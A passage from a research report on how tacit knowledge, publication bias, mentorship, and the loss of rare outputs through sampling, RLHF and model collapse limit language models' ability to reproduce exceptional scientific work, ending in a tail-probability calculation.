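Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. But openness would not have been enough, because the builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder had four contradictory theories of how they worked.

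*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, describes a typical mistake in building a laser. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, even without knowing why.

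Written information could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. A British group that filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group that used pieces of aluminium banister rail both built working lasers.

The study does not show that building the laser required personal contact. Collins accepts that someone could reinvent it, and a British and a French laboratory had a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians. Papers also improved. A later article included scale drawings and the manufacturers' part numbers, but a laboratory that planned to follow it still telephoned the authors first.

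### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins's second case was a measurement that only one group of physicists seemed able to make. The quality factor of a material describes how slowly its vibrations die away (it has nothing to do with the Q parameter of Sinatra and colleagues). For a crystal that vibrates f times a second,

time for the vibration to fall to 37% = quality factor / (πf)

Physicists wanted a material with a very high quality factor for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. In a sample vibrating 40,000 times a second, the amplitude takes about 13 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting value if the quality factor is 100 million, but less than three minutes if it is 20 million.

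Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, recounts that a group at Moscow State University had been reporting Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire for about twenty years. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland could not get above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. In 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still did not obtain a high value. The Glasgow group tried twenty more arrangements over three weeks with a crystal he had left behind. He then discovered in his notebooks that this crystal was not as good as he had told them.

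They kept going because watching him work had led them to trust him. In June 1999, after he had spent another week with them, they measured more than 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The table shows some of what they had learned.

| Part of the experiment | Glasgow's earlier practice | The Russian visitor's practice |
|---|---|---|
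| Thread holding the crystal | Steel piano wire | Very fine silk |
| Length of the thread | As in a full-scale detector | As short as possible |
| Grease on the thread | A commercial laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his nose or behind his ear |
| Pumping out air before a run | 2.5 hours | About half as long, except for final runs |
| When to accept a low reading | After a morning of similar results | After days of small adjustments |

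Some of this was already in print. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, mentioned that a fatty film such as pork fat was important, and it showed a crystal on a very short thread in a drawing that readers could easily take for a simplified diagram. A model trained on the book would have had these facts, but little indication of how much depended on them. The right amount of grease was even harder to describe, and the Glasgow physicists judged it by looking at the band it left on the crystal.

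As an easy improvement, Collins suggests that papers report how many attempts a result took and how often the experiment works now. A reader who knew that success had required 165 runs would not give up after ten. Personal contact was again helpful but perhaps not essential, since an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently in July 1999.

### Nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the same idea to a much larger technology in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would lose part of its ability to make nuclear weapons, and regaining it would be something like inventing them again.

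Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes the early attempts to copy the American bomb. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the design from the spy Klaus Fuchs in June 1945. Its scientists were excellent and Stalin gave the project top priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

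These delays are weaker evidence than the laser case, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took an enormous effort however good the instructions were. The British case also shows that having some of the right people is not always enough, since the knowledge in a big project is spread over thousands of people.

The interviews with designers are more relevant to a model of scientific work. By the 1990s, the American nuclear weapons laboratories had put much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines, but their designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full experience of weapons design. The designers had an interest in thinking themselves irreplaceable, and a ban on nuclear testing prevented anyone from checking their claim.

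### The search that papers leave out

A scientist may describe every detail of her equipment and still say little about how she reached her conclusion. The biologist Peter Medawar complained about this in a radio talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964). He answered yes, meaning that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not that they report false facts.

Scientific papers usually present results as if the scientists had observed them without expectations, and only then discuss what the results might mean. Medawar argued that scientists actually begin with a hypothesis, reached by guesswork or inspiration, which determines what they observe and which experiments they do. He wanted papers to put the discussion first. That would show what the scientists had expected, but not the hypotheses they dropped along the way.

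Failed attempts often leave no written record. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 studies that had passed the same competitive review before they began. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results, mainly because researchers did not write those up.

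A model trained on papers therefore gets far too many examples of success. If it imitated the final report of the sapphire measurement perfectly, it would go straight from the method to a high reading and skip the twenty arrangements that failed. It would learn how scientists describe a solution, but much less about what they do when they don't have one, which is most of the time in research on hard problems.

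### Learning from a master

If the best scientists know important things they don't publish, people who work beside them should have an advantage over people who only read their papers. Zuckerman found such a pattern in *Scientific Elite* (1977), for which she interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. Of 92 laureates who had done their prize-winning research there, 48 had worked as students or junior colleagues under older laureates. Those she interviewed said they had learned a way of working and a sense of what makes a problem important, more than particular facts.

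Tol (2024), in *The Nobel family*, traced 696 of 727 laureates to a single academic family tree. J. J. Thomson alone taught six future winners, including Bohr and Rutherford. But the size of the tree is not evidence of inherited skill. Of the laureates, 668 share an academic ancestor who taught in Basel in the seventeenth century, and he can hardly have taught them anything about choosing problems. A professor from that period may well be an academic ancestor of a large share of ordinary scientists too.

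Selection is a problem even for direct links. If laureates trained only 2% of all students but chose well enough to pick half of the future laureates, then half of all future laureates would have trained under a laureate even if the training had no effect. Students also choose their mentors. According to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, most of the laureates Zuckerman interviewed had been selective about their mentors, generally before either mentor or student had won.

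Prizes add another bias, because laureates can nominate their former students. *Nobel dynasties* (Tol, 2024) describes a study of economists in which, among candidates who were already good enough, those trained by a laureate seemed less likely to win. Tol presumes, however, that such training makes a candidate more likely to be considered in the first place.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) is the best attempt to deal with selection. It uses academic genealogies of nearly 40,000 scientists to compare mentors who later won a prize with mentors who never did. The two groups had similar records and reputations at the time, and their students seemed equally promising. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes, join the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field.

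Students did best if they worked on their own topics and wrote few papers with their mentor, so they were not simply continuing the mentor's research. In Kellogg Insight, Uzzi attributes the benefit to tacit knowledge, which he thinks mentors pass on best face to face. But the study did not measure tacit knowledge, and matching can only account for what is on record. A perceptive student might recognise an exceptional mentor years before a prize committee does, and the mentor might recognise the student's talent just as early.

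*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedicine, were more likely to succeed if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors had different expertise and they combined the two in their own work. Waldinger's study of the dismissals of professors in Nazi Germany remains the strongest evidence that good teachers matter, because the students' talent had nothing to do with which professors lost their jobs. But it does not show whether the students lost tacit knowledge, careful supervision or useful contacts.

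### Why the loss may be worst for exceptional scientists

Outstanding scientists may owe much of their success to choosing the right problem, which they do before there is anything to publish. Suppose a scientist considers ten ideas for each of the 100 papers she writes. Her publications show the 100 ideas she chose but not the 900 she rejected. A model could compare her choices with those of her contemporaries, but the comparison would not show which of their problems she had considered and found unpromising.

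There are also very few such people to learn from. If thousands of chemists leave out the same trick, one of them will probably mention it somewhere, in a thesis, a manual or an answer on a web forum. If only one scientist had a habit of thought and she left it out, nobody else who shared it could mention it. She also judged only the problems of her own time, so a model would have to infer from a few old cases how she would judge new ones.

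On the other hand, historians preserve far more of the private papers of famous scientists than of ordinary ones. Michael Faraday's laboratory diary has about 16,000 numbered entries, including his failures. Einstein's Zurich notebook from 1912 and 1913 shows that he considered equations close to those of general relativity and rejected them, about three years before he came back to them. The searches of the greatest scientists may therefore be the best documented, at least if they kept notes. But a few notebooks contain very little text compared with millions of finished papers, and even Einstein's leaves out the reasons for many of its steps.

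### Working out the missing thoughts

A reader can often guess what an author was thinking, and a model may be able to do the same. Yangjun Ruan, Neil Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treated a text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought:

P(text) = Σ P(thought) × P(text | thought)

Their method generates several thoughts for a passage and favours those that make the actual passage more probable. It then trains the model on the thoughts and the passage together, and the improved model generates better thoughts for the next round. A small model improved over at least three rounds. A small model trained on thoughts from a stronger model solved 25.4% of the problems in a competition mathematics test, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of original text.

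Liang Wang, Nan Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar gain in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. They added automatically written reasoning to ordinary training text and found that models reached the same performance with about a third as much data.

The invented thoughts only have to help predict the text. If the text is a tidied paper, the thoughts that best predict it may be tidy too, and many searches could have led to the same paper. The method is therefore good at filling in steps that any competent reader could reconstruct. It cannot recover a particular failed experiment that left no trace, though it may suggest plausible ones. A quantilizer's base distribution over invented thoughts would also no longer come from human data alone, and nobody can check how closely it matches what people think.

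Models also seem to contain much of the knowledge that scientists rarely write in papers. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work, which specialists wrote to cover tacit and visual knowledge as well as theory. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8%. Much of this knowledge was evidently relational in Collins's sense, and a model could piece it together from scattered sources. Answering a question about an experiment is still easier than doing the experiment, as the example of the physicists with the greased threads illustrates.

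### Trial, reward and recordings

A system can also learn by searching for solutions itself, without the missing record. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a model trained only by rewarding correct answers, with no human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on an American mathematics competition and learned to recheck its steps. This training produces the failed attempts that papers omit. It works best where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Each run in the sapphire experiment took hours and required a person to grease the thread, so a thousand attempts would have taken years.

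Another possibility is to record more of what experts do. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) showed in *Video PreTraining* how a small number of full records can make a much larger number of partial ones usable. Many online videos show people playing Minecraft, but not which keys they pressed. The researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keystrokes, trained a model to infer keystrokes from video, and used it to label 70,000 hours of other people's play. A system trained on the labeled videos, and then further trained by reward, could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. A scientific equivalent would need enough recordings of laboratory work to train the first model, and an experimenter's reasons are harder to infer from video than a player's keystrokes.

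For *Machine-Learning-Assisted Materials Discovery Using Failed Experiments* (2016), Paul Raccuglia and colleagues collected almost 4,000 reactions from a college laboratory's notebooks, including many unpublished failures. A model trained on these reactions chose conditions that produced the intended type of crystal 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. This was a narrow task in one laboratory, but it is direct evidence that unpublished failures contain useful information.

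### Learning to judge research ideas

Models may be able to learn the judgement that exceptional scientists exercise before they publish by training on later results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from AI research to predict which had worked better in experiments. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs published after its training data ended, while other leading models did no better than chance. On a set of ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

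*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used published papers to produce research goals and grading rubrics, then rewarded a model for plans that met the rubrics. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong and colleagues tried to train a model to do something closer to judging importance. They used 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one highly cited and the other not, and trained the model to predict which idea would have more impact. It did better than the leading general models of the time, including on later papers and in fields it had not been trained on. They then used its judgements as a reward to train a second model to propose ideas. These ideas scored higher for potential impact than those from the models they compared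 it with.

Such a judge learns the scientific community's taste as expressed in citations. Citations partly reflect fame, and the most novel papers receive them late, so the judge could give low scores to the ideas that an exceptional scientist would pick.

Being right about most pairs is also much easier than finding a very rare idea. Suppose that one idea in a million is great, that the judge's scores follow a bell curve, and that the judge scores a great idea above an ordinary one 77% of the time. A system that keeps the top-scoring 1% of ideas will keep only about 10% of the great ones. One in 100,000 of the remaining ideas will then be great, which is ten times the original rate, but most of the filtering still has to be done.

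### Imitating a scientist without her years of learning

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, makes a more general objection in *You Can't Imitation-Learn How to Continual-Learn* (2026). A person who works on a problem for years develops concepts she did not have at the start. Byrnes compares this with a program that learns a game by playing millions of rounds and adjusting its parameters after each one. A second model with fixed parameters could learn to imitate how the program plays at some stage. But to know how the program will play after a million more rounds, one generally has to run the learning process. On this view, a model of Einstein's writing in 1905 would not arrive at general relativity by continuing to write like him, because Einstein reached it through ten more years of learning.

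The objection does not apply to systems that keep training on their own results, although such systems are no longer only imitating people. It may also be too strong for models whose parameters are fixed. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Michael Laskin and colleagues (2022) recorded the complete histories of programs learning simple tasks. A model trained to predict these histories then improved at new tasks of the same kind without any change to its parameters, and faster than the programs it had learned from. However, the tasks were tiny compared with a scientific career, and the method needs an ordered record of every attempt, including failures, which no scientist has left.

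## How learned models lose the rare end of their data

Exceptional scientists wrote only a tiny share of the text a model learns from, and work like theirs can be even rarer in what the model writes. The main causes of this loss are limited data, rules that exclude unlikely words, training towards answers that people prefer, and training on text written by earlier models.

### Limited data

Suppose one text in a million is of some unusual kind, and a developer trains a model on a million texts chosen at random. The chance that the training data contain no example of it is

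(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

It takes about three million texts to reduce this chance to 5%. A model that set probabilities only by counting its training texts would give a missing kind of text a probability of zero, and no value of q could recover it.

Language models do better than this because they also give some probability to sentences they have never seen. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested how accurate those probabilities are. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language in which they could calculate every sentence's probability exactly. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others.

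The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off well before training ended. But one model's probabilities for sentences in its training data became almost exactly right after about five passes, however rare the sentence.

When LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words, the model they tested gave the garbled versions too much probability. The missing probability did not go to common sentences, and a model's tail can therefore contain more nonsense than the tail of its data. Nonsense is easy to filter out by scoring, so the main drawback for a quantilizer is that it needs more samples. These models were tiny by current standards, but their task was also easier than learning real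 English, because another model of the same type had generated the language.

Very rare outputs are hard to check for in a current model, since n samples will usually miss anything much rarer than one in n. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) looked for better methods on the simpler problem of estimating how often a random input makes a model produce a particular word. One method, importance sampling, oversamples inputs likely to produce that word and then corrects for the bias. If it makes those inputs 10,000 times as common, each success is weighted by 1/10,000, and a one-in-a-million event turns up about once in a hundred draws. But the researcher has to specify the rare output in advance, which nobody can do for an undiscovered idea.

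### Rules that exclude unlikely words

Because a model's tail contains nonsense, developers often prevent the model from choosing unlikely words. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable next words. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, allows the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling allows every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable word's. All three methods set the probability of every other word to zero.

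A rule that excludes little at each step can still exclude most long texts. If the forbidden words have a combined probability of 1% at every step, the chance that a thousand-word text contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Most forbidden words have close substitutes, so readers would rarely notice their absence. But if an original argument depends on an unexpected word at one point, the model may be unable to write that argument, however many samples a quantilizer draws.

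A developer can reverse this loss by sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff, though the model will then write more nonsense. But this cannot restore variety that later training has removed. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models trained to follow instructions gave similar answers to open-ended requests even at high temperatures. They also found that the templates that mark each speaker's turn in a conversation restrict what a model writes.

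### Training towards preferred answers

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Tuned models can be very repetitive. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100.

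One reason is that the KL divergence between two distributions depends on which of them supplies the average. If p is the probability of an answer among humans and m is its probability under the model, then

forward KL = Σ p × ln(p/m)

reverse KL = Σ m × ln(m/p)

Next-word training minimises the forward version, which averages over what people wrote and so penalises a model for neglecting any of it. The reverse version averages over what the model writes, so it penalises answers that people would rarely give but hardly penalises omissions. The table shows both penalties when 1% of people would take an unusual approach to a question.

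| Model's probability for the unusual approach | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| One in a million | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Zero | Infinite | 0.010 |

RLHF normally maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

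Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds under this formula, so in theory the reverse KL does not eliminate good but unusual answers. But the model learns from the answers it generates, and an answer that appears once in a million samples may never come up during training.

People's taste for the familiar makes matters worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if an untuned model gave it a higher probability. If the reward is an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability, the solution becomes

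new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

If α equals β, for example, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was 1,000 times less common than another of equal quality becomes a million times less common. A rare answer can still become more common than the other if the reward reflects its higher quality. To become as common as an answer that was originally a million times as common, it needs a quality advantage of about 14β without the bias and 28β with it.

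Researchers have also tried to find the stage of training at which variety disappears. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety, but a method that trains directly on human preferences reduced it. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all of a model's answers meant essentially the same thing. The example answers can matter too, because in another study it cites, Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used to tune it.

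### The Artificial Hivemind

Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and repeated each request 50 times per model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. With min-p sampling, which its developers had presented as a way to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers still exceeded 0.8. If these figures are a fair guide, sampling from several models adds less variety than one might expect.

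Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared its results only with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Answers that express different ideas in response to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison implied.

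Neither study has a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so a faithful model of human writing would often make it too. The researchers tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

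The models' answers contained 36 other comparisons, so the tail had not vanished, but 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors.

### Asking for less typical answers

Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost variety with verbalized sampling, in which a user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of a single joke. The model still gives its most typical reply, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list rather than the most typical joke. The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and recovered about two-thirds of the original model's diversity. Users can also target the tail directly by asking for answers with a probability below 10%.

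Asking a model to state probabilities with its answers may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method, verbalized sampling, did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. In one comparison using GPT-4o, 100 answers covered 93% of the possibilities with the simpler request and 87% with verbalized sampling. A model that can state probabilities also may not follow them when it answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts meant to correct this, including one that told a model it had chosen the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

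Rewording the prompt in other ways has a limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried variations such as asking models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not change significantly. Developers can instead change the training, and *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes methods that reward answers that are both rare and good.

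### Duplicate research ideas

Repetition also limits how much a system gains by generating more research ideas. To compare ideas from models and specialists, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. They gave the model the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, but all but about 200 ideas per topic were near-duplicates of earlier ones. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model generated more. Choosing the best of 4,000 was therefore closer to choosing the best of 200.

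The figure of 200 may be too low. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8, a threshold they chose after inspecting examples. If just 1% of pairs of different ideas exceeded that threshold, independently of one another, a new idea would have an 87% chance of matching at least one of 200 earlier ideas by accident. There is again no human baseline, and 4,000 ideas from specialists on one narrow topic would also contain many repeats.

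### Training on model outputs

The fourth cause is that later language models learn partly from the output of earlier ones, which makes up a growing share of online text. Anything that one generation loses is harder for the next to learn. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline "model collapse" in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They trained a series of small language models, each on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

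They explain the mechanism with a model that has to learn only the mean and variance of a bell curve. Each generation fits a curve to M samples from the previous one and then produces M samples for the next. If it estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean, then

expected variance after n generations = original variance × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

The variance estimate is slightly too small because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With M = 100, only 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations.

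Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues made this correction, but their curve still collapses. Random changes multiply across generations, and a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75% of the original. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink towards zero. With M = 100, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations, and the standard deviation to about 60%. If the mean hasn't moved, a value that was one in 1,000 is now one in 7 million, and a value that was one in a million is now rarer than one in 600 trillion. The mean also drifts at random, so a run may end up nearer to one of the old tails.

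The process is slow when the samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the bell curve takes roughly M generations to collapse. They also found that in a model that learns only how often each word occurs, a word that appears λ times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. The table gives closer estimates, calculated from the formula behind this bound.

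| Occurrences in the original data | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Whether a word survives depends on how many times it occurs, not on its share of the data. A word that occurs a hundred times is safe for many generations, but one that occurs once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first. An idea that only one scientist ever had could be similarly vulnerable, although a real language model can generalise in ways that a word counter cannot.

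### Whether collapse is inevitable

These calculations assume that each generation learns only from the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers are more likely to add synthetic text to the data they already have. In a simple regression model, they showed that the error grows steadily if new data replace the old, but stays below about 1.64 times its initial value if data accumulate. The limit exists because the contributions from successive generations shrink quickly:

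1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

They found the same contrast in experiments with small language models and models of images and molecules. Shumailov and colleagues had found only minor deterioration when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

Larger synthetic samples also help. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that doubling the number of samples in every generation keeps the expected squared error in the estimated mean of a bell curve with a variance of 1 at or below 2/n, where n is the initial number of samples. But after twenty generations, this requires about a million times as much data as at the start.

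Researchers now disagree less about the mathematics than about which case resembles practice and what counts as collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that the variance inevitably collapses if synthetic data fully replace real data, which is compatible with the result for accumulation. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argues that several of the predicted disasters are easy to avoid. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the severity depends on strong assumptions. But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in a theoretical model that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance (*Strong Model Collapse*, 2024).

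Rare ideas can become rarer even when average error is limited. Suppose each of ten generations adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start. Human text then makes up one-eleventh of the data. If a one-in-a-million idea in the human text never appears in the synthetic text, its frequency falls to one in 11 million. A model could still learn it, but a quantilizer would have to select more strictly to find it.

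### Rare text and excellent text

A model can lose rare outputs without losing excellent ones, because most rare text is bad. Suppose one text in a million is excellent, and tuning removes half of the other texts but none of the excellent ones. Measured diversity might fall sharply, but excellent texts would become twice as common.

Most of this research cannot distinguish these cases. LeBrun and colleagues measured probability, and the studies of model collapse mostly measured variance or average error. Jiang and colleagues used similarity scores, which measure only diversity, and collected human ratings of individual answers, but did not test whether the best answer among many had become worse. Zhang and colleagues measured both diversity and quality, but measured quality mainly as an average. Si and colleagues had experts review the model's top-ranked ideas, and acknowledge that their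 evaluation may miss the rare transformative ones.

A better test is to give a model many attempts before and after tuning and compare the best results. Yang Yue and colleagues did this for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with rewards for correct answers solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 50% to 95% but lowers it on a harder problem from 1% to 0.01%. Its average first-attempt success rate rises, but its chance of solving the harder problem within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%.

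This is direct evidence that tuning can remove excellent rare outputs, but the effect may depend on the training. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the original model did not find even with extensive sampling. Both studies used problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody has run a comparable test on research ideas, where identifying the best one could take years.

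### Fewer research topics

AI may also change what scientists write, and therefore what future models learn from. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics, and the researchers who cited them engaged 22% less with one another's work.

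One likely reason is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards established topics. The comparison does not prove that the tools caused the narrowing, because scientists choose whether to use them and some topics suit the tools better than others. The comparison also uses data going back decades, so most of the tools were not language models.

A 5% narrowing is small, and older papers on neglected subjects remain available for training. The difference in output may have a larger effect. If scientists who use AI write three times as many papers on a slightly narrower range of topics, work on other topics will shrink as a share of the literature even if nobody abandons it.

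## How far into the tail a base distribution must reach

A base distribution that has lost part of its tail may still contain great work if such work was not too rare to begin with. We can use the Q model to estimate how rare it was. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, based on the values that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to their physicists.

### A one-in-a-million scientist's best paper

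Suppose a scientist whose Q only one physicist in a million can match writes 100 papers. The target is a paper with as much impact as her best one.

1. The logarithm of Q has a variance of 0.21, so its standard deviation is 0.458. One in a million is 4.75 standard deviations above the median, which makes her Q e^(4.75 × 0.458), or about 8.8 times the median.
2. Her best paper has an even chance of passing the level that any one of her papers passes with probability 1 − 0.5^(1/100), or 0.69%. That is once in 145 papers, or 2.46 standard deviations above the median. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.964, so this level is e^(2.46 × 0.964), or about 10.7 times the median.
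3. Multiplying the two gives a target of about 95 times the impact of a median paper by a median scientist. In citations from the *Physical Review* journals over ten years, that means about 600 instead of six.
4. To find how often a base distribution reaches the target, divide the logarithm of the remaining multiple by the spread of log impact. For papers from the whole population, the spread is √(0.21 + 0.93) = 1.07, and ln(95)/1.07 is 4.26 standard deviations, or one paper in 100,000.

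| Papers written by | Target as a multiple of their median paper | Spread of log impact | Standard deviations above the median | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A median scientist | 95 | 0.96 | 4.72 | 1 in 850,000 |
| The whole population | 95 | 1.07 | 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A scientist at the median of the top 1% by Q | 29 | 0.96 | 3.50 | 1 in 4,200 |
| The one-in-a-million scientist | 10.7 | 0.96 | 2.46 | 1 in 145 |

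The median scientist writes 28 papers, so producing one such paper would take about 30,000 typical careers. The figure for the whole population assumes that every scientist is equally likely to write the next paper. Prolific authors have more weight in a collection of real papers, which raises the frequency to about one in 70,000.

Only about a third of the papers at this level come from scientists in the top 1% by Q. The rest come from less exceptional scientists who had better luck, and there are many more of these scientists. In this model, a base distribution can therefore include work as good as a one-in-a-million scientist's even if it includes no scientist that exceptional.

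The calculation extrapolates beyond the data. The 2,887 physicists wrote roughly 100,000 papers, so the sample should contain only one or two papers at the target level, and the highest Q among the physicists should be about five times the median. They also all had long careers, so the "median scientist" in the table is a successful physicist, and someone who is one in a million within that group is rarer than one in a million among all researchers.

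### If the spread is wrong

This far into the tail, small errors in the spread greatly change how rare the target is. If a model's spread is 10% too small, perhaps because later training made its outputs more alike, the target becomes about nine times rarer in the whole population, at one in 930,000. With a spread 20% too small, it is one in 20 million, and with a spread 10% too large, it is one in 19,000.

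The split between person and luck matters even more for an imitator of the median scientist. Janosov and colleagues attributed nearly half of the variance to the person, compared with 18% among the physicists. If that share is 45% and the total spread stays the same, the one-in-a-million scientist's best paper has about 210 times the impact of a median paper. The whole population would produce such a paper once in 3.8 million papers, so imitating the population is only about 40 times harder than before. The scientist in the top 1% would produce one in 210,000 papers, but the median scientist would need about 150 billion, which makes imitating the median scientist hopeless.

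### If the tail follows a power law

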